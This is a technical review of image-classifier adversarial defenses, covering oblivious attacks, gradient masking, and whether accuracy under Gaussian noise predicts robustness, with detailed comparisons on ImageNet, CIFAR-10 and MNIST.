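Liao's group measured 75% accuracy on a system that the field's default attack reduces to zero because they computed their adversarial examples on classifiers without the denoiser and only then put the denoiser in front. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their "white-box" attacks are oblivious attacks, in which the attacker doesn't know there is a defense. Athalye and Carlini reply that security against oblivious attackers is not useful, since any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defense.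 They add that many earlier schemes had already achieved this kind of security.

An oblivious test measures the wrong error set. Let f be the classifier and g the step that alters the image, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). The attack finds a point x that f labels wrongly. f may well label g(x) correctly, and the test then counts a success for the defense. But the test doesn't search for the defended system's own errors, which are the points x for which f(g(x)) is wrong. These may be just as close to the clean image as the errors of f.

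The same gap runs through most of the original evaluations:

| Defense | Obstacle to the gradient | Did the original attacks take the defense into account? |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction (Guo and colleagues) | Shattered | No |
| JPEG compression (Guo and colleagues) | Shattered | No |
| Total variance minimization (Guo and colleagues) | Shattered and random | No |
| Pixel deflection (Prakash and colleagues) | Shattered and random | No |
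| Guided denoiser (Liao and colleagues) | None | No |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | Stochastic | Partly, with up to 21 of 12,528 combinations |

In five of the six cases, gradient masking cannot explain the reported accuracy, because the attacks never used a gradient that passed through the defense. Masking would have mattered if the designers had gone on to attack the whole system with standard tools. Such an attack would have immediately broken only the guided denoiser.

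Some of the attacks also made the defenses look better than they were. DeepFool, which both Prakash's and Xie's groups used, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Its adversarial examples therefore lie just inside the error set, where almost any disturbance can push them out again. A defense can do this without moving the nearest error any further away. In Xie's diagnostic tests, Inception-v3 labeled 0.9% of DeepFool's examples correctly when the image was in the positions used to generate them, and 97.2% when it was shifted by a single pixel. The same shift raised accuracy by only about three to four points against a one-step attack that uses the whole perturbation budget.

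### The result in noise

Ford and colleagues measured each defense's accuracy on ImageNet images with increasing levels of Gaussian noise, using ten trials per point and error bars of one standard deviation. None of the six methods improved performance in the noise. An undefended network trained on noise of up to σ = 0.4 was much more accurate, which showed that the test could detect an improvement. They published the accuracies as curves, without a table of values.

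This is unsurprising for some of the defenses. Rounding to 8 levels moves each value by at most 0.07, so an image with noise of level 0.2 stays very noisy. Enlarging an image by up to 10% and adding a black border leaves most of the noise in place, and pixel deflection replaces only about one pixel in a thousand.

The public JPEG files of noisy images, on which the noise-trained classifier did so much worse, provide further evidence about JPEG compression. An ordinary Inception-v3 was also less accurate on these files than on images with the noise added in memory. Its average accuracy fell from 40.3% to 36.6% for Gaussian noise, and from 38.7% to 34.3% and from 38.0% to 34.7% for two other types of noise. The files were not compressed as a defense, and the compression settings may differ from those in Guo's tests, but the comparison agrees with the main result, since compression if anything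 made noisy images harder to classify.

The other methods also failed to lower error under noise, even though they include real denoising. Total variance minimization is a standard way to remove noise from pictures, and so is the wavelet method that follows pixel deflection. Their failure probably has to do with their settings. Prakash's group tuned their denoiser with a noise parameter of 0.04, and Liao's group trained theirs on adversarial changes of at most 16/255, or about 0.06, per value. Neither was meant for noise several times larger. Modern learned denoisers can remove heavy noise, so they could lower noise error whether or not they stop an attacker.

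### Would the designers have caught the problem?

Ford and colleagues conclude from the experiment that if the designers of these defenses had run such an analysis, they could have found that their methods relied on vanishing gradients and did not improve robustness.

The second half of that claim is more plausible. The guided denoiser's reported accuracy at 4/255 was almost equal to its clean accuracy. If that robustness had been real, nearly every correctly labeled image would have had an ℓ∞ distance of more than 4/255 to the nearest error. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which gives n = 268,203 values. For a flat boundary facing in a random direction, the ℓ2 distance is then about 413 times the ℓ∞ distance, or 6.5. Noise of level 0.4 would have to push the image 16 standard deviations toward the boundary to cause an error, which almost never happens. Even if the classifier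 relied on far fewer pixels, so that the factor was 59 instead of 413, the noise error on these images would be only about 1%. A designer who believed both the claim and the half-space model should therefore have expected noise error to fall sharply, and treated an unchanged noise error as a serious warning.

The check would not have shown the designer what was wrong, though, because it gave the same result for the guided denoiser, whose gradient was fine, and for bit-depth reduction, whose gradient was useless. The designer would still have had to examine the evaluation to learn why it missed the nearby errors.

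Liao's group could also have reasonably answered the warning by saying that they had built a tool for small adversarial changes, and that its failure on heavy noise only showed the limits of its range. That answer could be right in principle. If a denoiser perfectly removed every change of up to 16/255 and did nothing about larger ones, the defended system would be robust at that budget and still fail the noise check, like the artificial classifier that is right only close to each test image. The half-space model implies that trained networks do not behave this way, but a designer in 2017 had little reason to assume that. Prakash and colleagues started from the opposite observation, that classifiers tolerate ordinary noise well but are easy to attack, and built their defense on that difference.

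Guo's group stated that their attacker did not know the defense, and listed attacks designed to get around it as future work. That statement and the footnote from Liao's group already gave reviewers grounds for doubt, even without a noise test. The noise check would have added a number, which is harder to overlook than a footnote. It would also have been easy to run, because the code for pixel deflection, the guided denoiser, the resizing method and Guo's transformations was public.

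### Six failures and no successes

Ford's group ran the experiment retrospectively, already knowing that all six defenses were broken. The ImageNet comparison included no working defense because, they explain, no robust ImageNet model was publicly available. The closest candidates, the networks from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, improved robustness to PGD only minimally.

A useful check has to fail broken defenses and pass sound ones, and the ImageNet experiment tests only whether it fails broken ones. A check that failed every defense would have produced the same six verdicts. The noise-trained network shows that noise error can fall, but not that it falls when a model becomes harder to attack. The calculation for the guided denoiser doesn't show this either, because it assumes a flat boundary out to very large distances, and nobody had a robust ImageNet classifier on which to test that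 assumption. Ford and colleagues had to use smaller images to test the check on a robust model.

The evidence on broken defenses is also limited because it covers only six. Even if these were a random sample of all broken defenses, detecting all six would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 61%. They are not a random sample. Three of them are transformations from Guo's paper, and all six alter the input, so they may well fail in noise for related reasons. Ford's group do not explain how they chose the six. They omit Guo's other two transformations, random cropping and a method that rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images, although Athalye's team had broken those as well. They also give no settings for the defenses, and some of these matter. Guo's group got much better results when they retrained the network on transformed images, and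 such retraining could also change the noise error.

However, the testers had little room to influence the result. The noise check has few settings to adjust apart from the noise level, and they reported results for a range of levels. Knowing that a defense is broken helps an attacker much more than it helps someone who only counts errors under random noise.

### Defenses broken since then

The natural next step would be to run the check on defenses that have not yet been broken, or at least on a set that its inventors did not choose, such as the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented in 2020. No one seems to have published such a test, although noise results for individual defenses could easily have gone unnoticed in an appendix.

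Researchers looking for a quick test for gradient masking mostly examined how attacks behave. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs, such as an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports this sign in Adversarial Interpolation, a published defense whose accuracy PGD could not reduce to 0% with perturbations of any size. But a defense can mask gradients without showing these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a trend of treating the five signs as a sufficient test and gives a counterexample.

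The thirteen defenses from 2020 would test the noise check more severely than the six from 2019 did, because their designers had mostly avoided the basic mistake of attacking a system that lacks the defense, and because the defenses are more varied. For example, k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest outputs of each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which its designers intended to make gradients useless. Small changes to the input then cause large jumps in the network's predictions, so its error under noise could plausibly rise, fall or stay the same, and would have to be measured.

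Most of the thirteen defenses turned out to add no robustness, but a few were still more robust than their baseline model after Tramèr and colleagues attacked them. For those few, a tester would have to judge whether a modest fall in noise error matches a modest gain in robustness, which is harder than noticing that nothing has changed. Several others try to detect and reject adversarial examples. Before running the check on these, the tester has to decide whether a rejected noisy image counts as an error. If it doesn't, a detector could pass by refusing to label anything that looks noisy.

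## Two adversarially trained classifiers, one that passes and one that fails

Testing the broken ImageNet defenses could show only that bad defenses fail the noise check. To see whether robust classifiers pass it, Ford and colleagues tested two networks that Mądry's group had released in 2017. Both were adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks and had kept most of their reported robustness when outsiders attacked them in that norm. One classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mostly white strokes on a black background, with 28 by 28 = 784 pixel values per image.

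### The CIFAR-10 classifier

CIFAR-10-C is a public set of CIFAR-10 test images with common kinds of damage at five severities. Ford and colleagues ran the released classifier and an ordinary one on it and averaged the accuracy over the severities:

| Damage | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% |
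| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% |

Speckle noise changes each pixel by a random amount that scales with its brightness. Shot noise simulates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor. Impulse noise replaces randomly chosen pixels with extreme values. The adversarially trained classifier makes about half as many errors as the ordinary one on speckle noise, fewer than half as many on shot noise, and a third fewer on impulse noise, even though its accuracy on clean images is about eight points lower. Shot noise lowers the ordinary classifier's accuracy by about 36 points and the adversarially trained one's by less than five.

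The half-space argument still applies, although none of these is Gaussian noise of a fixed level. If the noise at each pixel i is independent of the rest and has standard deviation sᵢ, the total noise moves the image toward a flat boundary by a random amount with variance u₁²s₁² + … + uₙ²sₙ². When many pixels contribute, that amount is approximately normally distributed, so the half-space formula holds with an averaged noise level in place of σ. For Gaussian noise itself, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised, on average, the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified, so the classifier passes the check.

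The classifier that passes the noise check would have failed one based on fog or contrast. In the mildest fog it trails the ordinary classifier by about eight points, the same gap as on clean images. In the thickest fog its accuracy is 44.2%, against 76.6% for the ordinary classifier. The argument for the noise check doesn't cover this kind of damage, because fog and low contrast change large areas of the image together instead of scattering small independent changes over it. Adversarial training may even make low contrast harder to handle, because it teaches a classifier to ignore faint differences between pixels, and lowering the contrast makes every difference faint. A tester who checked accuracy under image damage in general, instead of under noise, could reject one of the few defenses that had held up.

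### The MNIST classifier

The MNIST classifier looked more successful. Mądry and colleagues allowed the attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, about ten times the limit for CIFAR-10. A one-step attack of that size cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under their strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starting points.

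The adversarially trained network did much worse than an ordinary network on noisy images. With Gaussian noise of level 0.3, Ford and colleagues measured 78.2% accuracy, against 96.9% for the ordinary network, or about seven times as many errors. With pepper noise, which here sets each pixel to an extreme value with probability 0.2, accuracy was 27.5% against 81.4%. With Gaussian noise restricted to the 100 directions in which the data vary most, it was 47.1% against 63.3%. The adversarially trained network did better only when they randomly warped the digits, at 93.2% against 89.5%.

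### How a threshold stops the attack but not the noise

The explanation is in the network's first layer. An ordinary network of this design has 32 filters there, each of which computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image. Mądry and colleagues inspected the adversarially trained network and found that it used only three of the 32, and that each of the three had a single weight that was not zero. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time. Its output is zero until the pixel's value x passes a threshold, and then rises in proportion. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the approximate filters of one of the released networks:

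0.6 · max(0, x − 0.3), 1.34 · max(0, x − 0.3) and 0.86 · max(0, x − 0.7)

Training had placed the thresholds at the attacker's budget, 0.3, and at 1 minus the budget. Nobody had programmed this.

Thresholding works on MNIST because nearly all of its pixels are black or white. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of them are near 0 and 8% are near 1. The mechanism is easier to follow if we simplify the filters to a single threshold at 0.5, so that the network treats every pixel as either black or white.

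An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which the network still treats as black. A white pixel can fall only to 0.7, which the network still treats as white. The attacker can change how the network treats a pixel only if its original value was between 0.2 and 0.8. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, at most 6% of the image, or 47 pixels, can be changed this way. These gray pixels lie mostly along the edges of the strokes, so the attacker can make a stroke a little thicker or thinner but cannot draw anything new on the background.

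Gaussian noise has no upper limit. At σ = 0.3, a black pixel rises above 0.5 whenever its noise exceeds 1.67 standard deviations, which happens with probability

1 − Φ(0.5/0.3) ≈ 4.8%

If all 784 pixels were black, the noise would turn about 37 of them white on average. With 82% black, it turns about 31 white. That is fewer than the 47 pixels open to the attacker, so the count alone doesn't explain the damage. Position matters more, because the noise scatters isolated white dots over the background, where the attacker could never put any. The training examples contained no such dots, since the attack that produced them had the same budget.

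The noise pushes about 16% of black pixels past the real threshold of 0.3, roughly 100 per image, though many only barely cross it. At σ = 0.1, only about one pixel per image would cross it, so a tester who tried only low noise levels might see nothing wrong.

Mu and Gilmer's *MNIST-C* (2019) is a good test of this explanation, although they did not design it as one. They applied 15 kinds of damage to MNIST images and compared an ordinary network with several defended ones. On impulse noise, which turns black pixels white, a network with Mądry's adversarial training had 57.5% accuracy, against 95.2% for the ordinary one. On shot noise the two were nearly equal, at 98.1% and 98.3%. Shot noise grows with brightness and leaves a black pixel black, so it cannot push the background past a threshold. Increasing the brightness can push it past the threshold, and this reduced the adversarially trained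 network to 44.6%, against 97.3% for the ordinary one. Two other adversarially trained networks, from a different research group, showed the same pattern, with 55.7% and 50.3% on impulse noise. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports severe drops for adversarially trained networks on Mu and Gilmer's benchmark.

Thresholding alone probably doesn't explain why Mądry's network is so sensitive to stray dots. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a network that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying the image. They then added salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of white and black dots, until each network made an error. The rounding network and an ordinary one both typically withstood 44 changed pixels, while Mądry's network withstood only 13.5.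 Mądry and colleagues noticed that the second layer of their network had an unusually wide range of weights, which may amplify any dot that gets past the first layer.

Schott's group also found that the two networks were almost equally robust to Gaussian noise. For the median image, the smallest noise that caused an error had a length of 5.4 for Mądry's network and 5.2 for the ordinary one. This fits poorly with the sevenfold difference in errors that Ford's group measured, but Schott's figure describes the median image, while a noise error of 21.8% can come entirely from a vulnerable minority of images.

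### Why the half-space model fails here

Ford and colleagues write that the MNIST network violates their linearity assumption, and the published figures are enough to confirm it. Suppose that the boundary near an image were flat and that no ℓ∞ change of 0.3 could reach it. The Euclidean distance to the boundary would then be more than 0.3 times the sum |u₁| + … + |uₙ|. Since σ is also 0.3, the noise error would be less than

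Φ( −(|u₁| + … + |uₙ|) )

If the decision depended equally on k pixels, the sum would be √k, so with as few as ten pixels the noise error would be below 0.1%. But the network mislabels 21.8% of the noisy images, and PGD fools it on only 10.7% of images. Even if noise always caused an error on the images that PGD can fool, the remaining 89.3% would need an average noise error of about 12%. With a flat boundary, that is possible only if the decision depends on hardly more than one pixel, which can't be true of an accurate digit classifier.

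Large changes to a few pixels reach the real error set, but small changes to all the pixels at once don't. There are very many ways to choose those few pixels, and a single flat boundary can represent only one of them, so it doesn't match the error set's shape.

The CIFAR-10 network had no such shortcut because the pixel values of photographs are spread over the whole range from dark to bright. Any threshold would have many pixels just below it that a small change could push across. To resist the attack, the network had to become less sensitive to small changes in general, which also helps against noise.

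### False alarm or fair warning?

This is a false alarm by the strict definition. The network failed the noise check even though Mądry's group had correctly claimed that it was robust to ℓ∞ changes of 0.3. A reviewer who relied on the check would have rejected what was then the best MNIST defense.

Later tests in other norms make the check look better. Two more measures are useful here: the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels changed at all. Schott and colleagues attacked the released network. Tramèr and Boneh attacked a copy that they had trained in the same way. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each group combined its attacks:

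| Norm and budget | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained network | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% | 88% | Schott and colleagues |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8% | 35% | Schott and colleagues |
| ℓ0, 12 pixels | 19% | 0% | Schott and colleagues |
| ℓ2, 2 | 8.5% | 11.3% | Tramèr and Boneh |
| ℓ1, 10 | 12.4% | 12.1% | Tramèr and Boneh |

The network gained little or no robustness outside the ℓ∞ norm, and it became weaker against attacks on a few pixels, where the typical number of pixels an attacker had to change fell from nine to four. Even within the ℓ∞ norm, the protection ends abruptly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that the accuracy of a network of this kind fell from 92% at a budget of 0.3 to 7% at 0.4, as one would expect from a threshold at 0.3.

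The check would also have caught a real mistake. Besides their main claim, Mądry and colleagues wrote that the MNIST network had significant resistance to ℓ2 attacks, with quite good accuracy even at a budget of 4.5. They had measured this with PGD, which relies on gradients that the thresholds mask. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few black pixels past 0.3, but the three filters are flat below the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to choose. Tramèr and Boneh measured 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD at a budget of 2. An attack that uses only the network's decisions cut it to 14.0%. This problem doesn't affect the ℓ∞ results, because no attack within the ℓ∞ budget can push a black pixel past the threshold.

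The check was therefore wrong about the claim "this network resists ℓ∞ changes of 0.3", but right about the claim "this network resists small changes" and about the ℓ2 claim. Schott and colleagues describe the defense as overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh find "overfitted" somewhat unfair, because the network does exactly what its designers trained it to do.

They also argue that the weakness in other norms may be unavoidable. Their example is a two-class problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually agrees with the label, while each weak feature is only very slightly correlated with it. An ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the correlation of every weak feature at once but barely affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker can use the whole budget to reverse the strong feature. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average better than chance,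 50% accuracy, against the two attacks. The best ℓ∞ defense in this setting uses the strong feature alone. As the conversion between norms showed, an ℓ∞ claim implies a large fall in noise error only when the decision depends on many values, so a valid ℓ∞ defense for such data may fail the noise check.

Training against ℓ∞ changes seems to help more against other attacks on real photographs than on MNIST digits. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks rose from 0% to 16.4%, whereas the MNIST network's accuracy under ℓ1 attacks did not improve. This difference matches the noise results for the two released classifiers.

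Attempts to replace adversarial training with pixel rounding have had mixed results. Mądry and colleagues tried to build in by hand what their network had learned, and PGD fooled the result on every test image. However, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that rounding the input made an ordinary network similarly robust to Mądry's, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) found nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1 after adding a thresholding layer. Schott's rounding network, which faced a wider range of attacks, kept 64% accuracy at 0.3, compared with 88% for Mądry's. Much of the MNIST result therefore comes from a property of the data that photographs lack. A tester who gets a failing result should check how the pixel values are distributed and run gradient-free attacks in several norms before calling the defense broken.

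### The claim that the two kinds of robustness are independent

Later in 2019, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici raised a broader objection in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. If that were true of noise in particular, the noise check would have no basis.

They trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes: birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. One network had standard training, and four had adversarial training with different attacks. They then measured how well each network coped with ten common perturbations, using a score equal to accuracy on the perturbed images divided by accuracy on clean ones:

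| Perturbation | Standard network | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Flip | 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.79 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.95 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Color change | 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Brightness change | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
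| Low contrast | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

Laugros and colleagues based their conclusion on the mean, which hardly moved because large gains and large losses cancelled out. All four adversarially trained networks did better in Gaussian noise and worse at low contrast, as did the CIFAR-10 classifier that Ford's group tested. Only the noise result matters for the noise check, and it is consistent with the check.

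The mean also depends on which perturbations go into it. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training raised the overall average from 76.3% to 80.9%. Laugros and colleagues criticize a closely related benchmark, ImageNet-C, for including three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations or translations, and they built their own list to correct this. Their list may well be better for predicting how a network will perform in a factory or a car, but it is not better for judging a defense, because the theory yields a prediction about noise but not about rotation.

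The Gaussian noise figures from Laugros and colleagues still need some caution, because each score is the ratio of accuracy in noise to accuracy on clean images. The standard network labeled 83% of clean images correctly, so its score of 0.81 means about 67% accuracy in noise. A network with a score of 0.95 is more accurate in noise only if its clean accuracy is above 71%, which is 12 points below the standard network's. Laugros and colleagues report only ratios for the adversarially trained networks, so their figures don't show whether those networks made fewer errors in noise than the standard one. Ford's CIFAR-10 figures are firmer evidence because they show an improvement in accuracy itself.

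The objection is stronger in the other direction, because low noise error doesn't prove adversarial robustness. Laugros and colleagues also trained a network on all ten perturbations. Its Gaussian noise score rose to 0.96, as high as that of any adversarially trained network, but its score under PGD was 0.01, against 0.00 for the standard network. Classifiers trained on noise therefore need separate treatment. The noise check only requires that a real gain in adversarial robustness should reduce noise error, which happened on photographs but not on MNIST.

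Laugros and colleagues found that a network trained on Gaussian, salt-and-pepper or speckle noise also coped well with the other two, so they kept only Gaussian noise in their list. The MNIST results contradict this finding too. There, an adversarially trained network looks normal or badly damaged depending on whether the test uses shot noise or impulse noise. Running the check with two different kinds of noise takes little extra work and would expose such a case.

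### Larger collections and recent models

This sample is small, with only two released networks and four small ones, all from 2017 to 2019. The number of robust models available is now much larger. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a leaderboard that already held more than 120 evaluations and offered over 80 models that anyone could download and run in a few lines of code.

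However, the sample is unusual because Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization loop on each input. They exclude these because standard attacks can't evaluate them reliably. The same rules would exclude most of the defenses that Ford's group flagged. The sample can therefore be used to measure how often the noise check raises a false alarm on robust models, but not how often it catches broken ones.

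RobustBench also ranks models on common image damage, but by a single average over all types and severities. Results for noise are only in the more detailed breakdown that Croce and colleagues publish alongside it. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tests several adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10-C and finds that its own method has the highest accuracy at every severity. However, each figure is an average over 19 kinds of damage, so it doesn't show accuracy under noise alone, and the comparison has no undefended classifier as a baseline.

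Such averages can hide a drop in noise error, which is what the check is meant to detect. Four of the 19 kinds of damage are noise. If a defense cut error by 20 points on all four, average accuracy would rise by only about four points, and a loss of little more than five points on each of the other 15 would cancel that gain. These results therefore don't show whether the robust classifiers of 2025 and 2026 have low noise error.

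This question would be easy to settle. RobustBench now has an ImageNet leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, which includes the kind of robust classifiers that the original ImageNet experiment lacked, and their noise error could be measured directly.

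## Classifiers trained on noise, which pass too easily

A designer can lower a classifier's noise error without considering attacks by adding noise to the training images, a method called Gaussian data augmentation. Ford and colleagues picked a random noise level between zero and a chosen maximum for each image, added noise of that level, and trained the classifier to predict the original label. The maximum was 0.1 or 0.4 for their CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.4 for ImageNet.

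Training on noise adds almost no computation because it only requires drawing random numbers, while adversarial training runs an attack on every image. It also lowers accuracy only slightly. The ImageNet classifier labeled 74.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.9% for the same network without noise training. Anyone could add noise training to a defense and improve its result on the noise check.

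### The wrong order

Ford and colleagues tested the noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on the same damaged images as Mądry's adversarially trained one:

| Damage | Adversarially trained | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Noise up to σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 81.8% | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Shot noise | 82.8% | 91.8% | 84.6% |
| Impulse noise | 68.8% | 81.5% | 84.5% |

The ordinary classifier scored between 53% and 63%, so all three pass the noise check easily, and both noise-trained classifiers do better than the adversarially trained one. But when Ford and colleagues ran a 100-step PGD attack, adversarial training gave more robustness than noise training, which improved it only moderately.

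Laugros and colleagues measured a much larger gap between the network they had trained on all ten perturbations, including Gaussian noise, and the one they had trained on PGD examples. The attacks had full access to each network and used ℓ∞ budgets between about 1/255 and 13/255. As before, each score is a ratio to accuracy on clean images:

| Test | Standard network | Trained on ten perturbations | Trained on PGD examples |
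|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One-step attack | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| PGD aimed at the least likely label | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The two trained networks have almost identical noise scores, but one has some robustness and the other has practically none. The first network did not train on noise alone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise training. Still, a tester who saw only the top row would have no reason to prefer the second network.

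### Why low noise error is not enough

Part of the reason these classifiers pass too easily applies even if every decision boundary is flat. An image can then resist an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 only if its noise error at σ = 0.1 is below Φ(−5), or about three in ten million. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noise at this σ, and about 40% of test images still had a noise error of at least one in 1,000. By the half-space formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 3.09 × 0.1, or about 0.31. A test with one noisy copy per image cannot distinguish a noise error of one in 1,000 from one of three in ten million, because it will usually find no error in either case.

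Clean accuracy also affects the ranking. The adversarially trained classifier labels 87.3% of clean images correctly, while the noise-trained one labels 91.1% correctly even with speckle noise. The adversarially trained classifier was therefore very unlikely to rank higher, however far its correctly classified images were from an error. This matters less when the check compares a defense with an undefended model, as its inventors intended, than when someone uses it to rank two defenses.

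The rest of the explanation is that boundaries are not flat. If they were, the speckle results would suggest that noise training had multiplied the typical adversarial distance by about four, and adversarial training by a little under three. In direct measurements, Ford and colleagues found that noise training did more than adversarial training to raise the noise level at which 1% of an image's noisy copies were misclassified, but less to raise the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find.

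Noise training minimizes the average loss over random noise, whereas adversarial training minimizes the largest loss within the budget. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out that nearly all noisy copies of an image lie close to the surface of a sphere around it. Training at a single noise level therefore lowers the average loss on that surface but guarantees nothing inside it. For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.1, the sphere has a radius of 5.54, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 stays far inside it.

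Ford and colleagues drew noise levels from the whole range down to zero, so some of their noisy copies lay inside the sphere. But they lay in random directions, and an attacker needs only one particular direction. Suppose a classifier mislabels an image only if a change is shorter than 2 overall and moves the image more than 0.2 along one direction u. An attacker can cause this error with a change just over 0.2 long. Random noise has less than a one in 50 million chance of causing it at any noise level. At high levels the change is too long, and at levels below about 0.036, where the change is short enough, a movement of 0.2 along u is more than 5.5 standard deviations. Ford's group trained for 200 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the classifier saw about 10 million noisy copies, with only 200 of each image, and training would probably never reveal or remove such an error.

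The example is artificial, and the real classifiers were less extreme. In Ford and colleagues' measurements, the noise-trained classifiers stayed fairly close to the half-space prediction. The adversarially trained classifier exceeded the prediction, so the order is wrong partly because the noise check undervalues adversarial training.

### Would a different noise catch it?

The obvious countermeasure is to test with a kind of noise that the designer did not use. Laugros and colleagues' results suggest that this won't work on photographs. They trained three networks on one kind of noise each and tested every network on all three kinds:

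| Training noise | Gaussian | Salt-and-pepper | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Speckle | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

No noise-trained network scores below 0.96 on any kind of noise. Ford's CIFAR-10 classifiers had likewise trained only on Gaussian noise, but they did well on speckle, shot and impulse noise. This is roughly what we'd expect from the geometry, since all these kinds of noise change pixels independently and so move the image in a nearly random direction. Testing with a second kind of noise still helps find classifiers like Mądry's MNIST network, but it doesn't show whether a classifier was trained on noise.

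Training on other perturbations interferes less with the noise check. When Laugros and colleagues trained a network on nine of their perturbations and left out Gaussian noise, its Gaussian noise score was 0.83, barely above the standard network's 0.81. The noise check therefore still works for a classifier trained on blur, rotation and changes of brightness.

Testing at several noise levels can expose a classifier trained only on images with one level of noise. Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images with noise of level 0.05, then measured its average loss on 1,000 test images at levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose in both directions, so the network did worse on clean images than on images with noise near the training level. They call this σ-overfitting. Under the half-space model, more noise can only increase the error on an image that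 the classifier labels correctly, so a curve that falls before it rises is a warning sign, though the dip may be harder to see in the error rate than in the loss, which Kireev's group plotted. But the sign is easy to remove. Adding noise to only half of the training images reduced the overfitting and also raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2%. Training on a range of noise levels, as Ford's group did, should have a similar effect.

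Averaging over a broader set of image damage still wrongly ranks noise-trained classifiers above adversarially trained ones. On the CIFAR-10-C damage types that Ford and colleagues averaged, the classifier trained on noise up to 0.1 scored 81.2% and the adversarially trained one 80.9%. Kireev's group measured 85.0% for their better noise-trained network and 83.4% for a network with plain ℓ2 adversarial training. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) uses a score that divides the error on each type of damage by the ordinary classifier's error, so the ordinary classifier gets 100 and lower is better. Noise training scored 98 and adversarial training 108. The adversarially trained classifier looks worse than no defense because the score gives great weight to fog and low contrast, on which an ordinary classifier makes few errors.

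Single types of damage can separate the two methods, but not reliably. On low-contrast images, noise training up to 0.1 reduced accuracy to 58.9%, compared with 77.0% for the adversarially trained classifier and 92.2% for the undefended one. The two trained classifiers are in the right order, but the undefended one should not come first. On zoom blur, all three are in the right order, with 82.8% for the adversarially trained classifier, 79.9% for the undefended one and 77.2% for the noise-trained one. On defocus blur, the undefended classifier comes first again. Unlike with noise, no argument explains why error under blur should track adversarial distance, and a designer could train on blur as easily as on noise. Laugros and colleagues found that networks trained on one kind of blur scored at least 0.89 on three others.

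### What the JPEG files revealed

One change did expose the noise-trained ImageNet classifier, although nobody had intended it as a test: the JPEG compression of the public noisy pictures. Ford and colleagues measured these accuracies, averaged over five severities:

| Noise | In memory: ordinary | In memory: noise-trained | JPEG files: ordinary | JPEG files: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
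| Gaussian | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Impulse | 38.0% | 66.4% | 34.7% | 37.7% |

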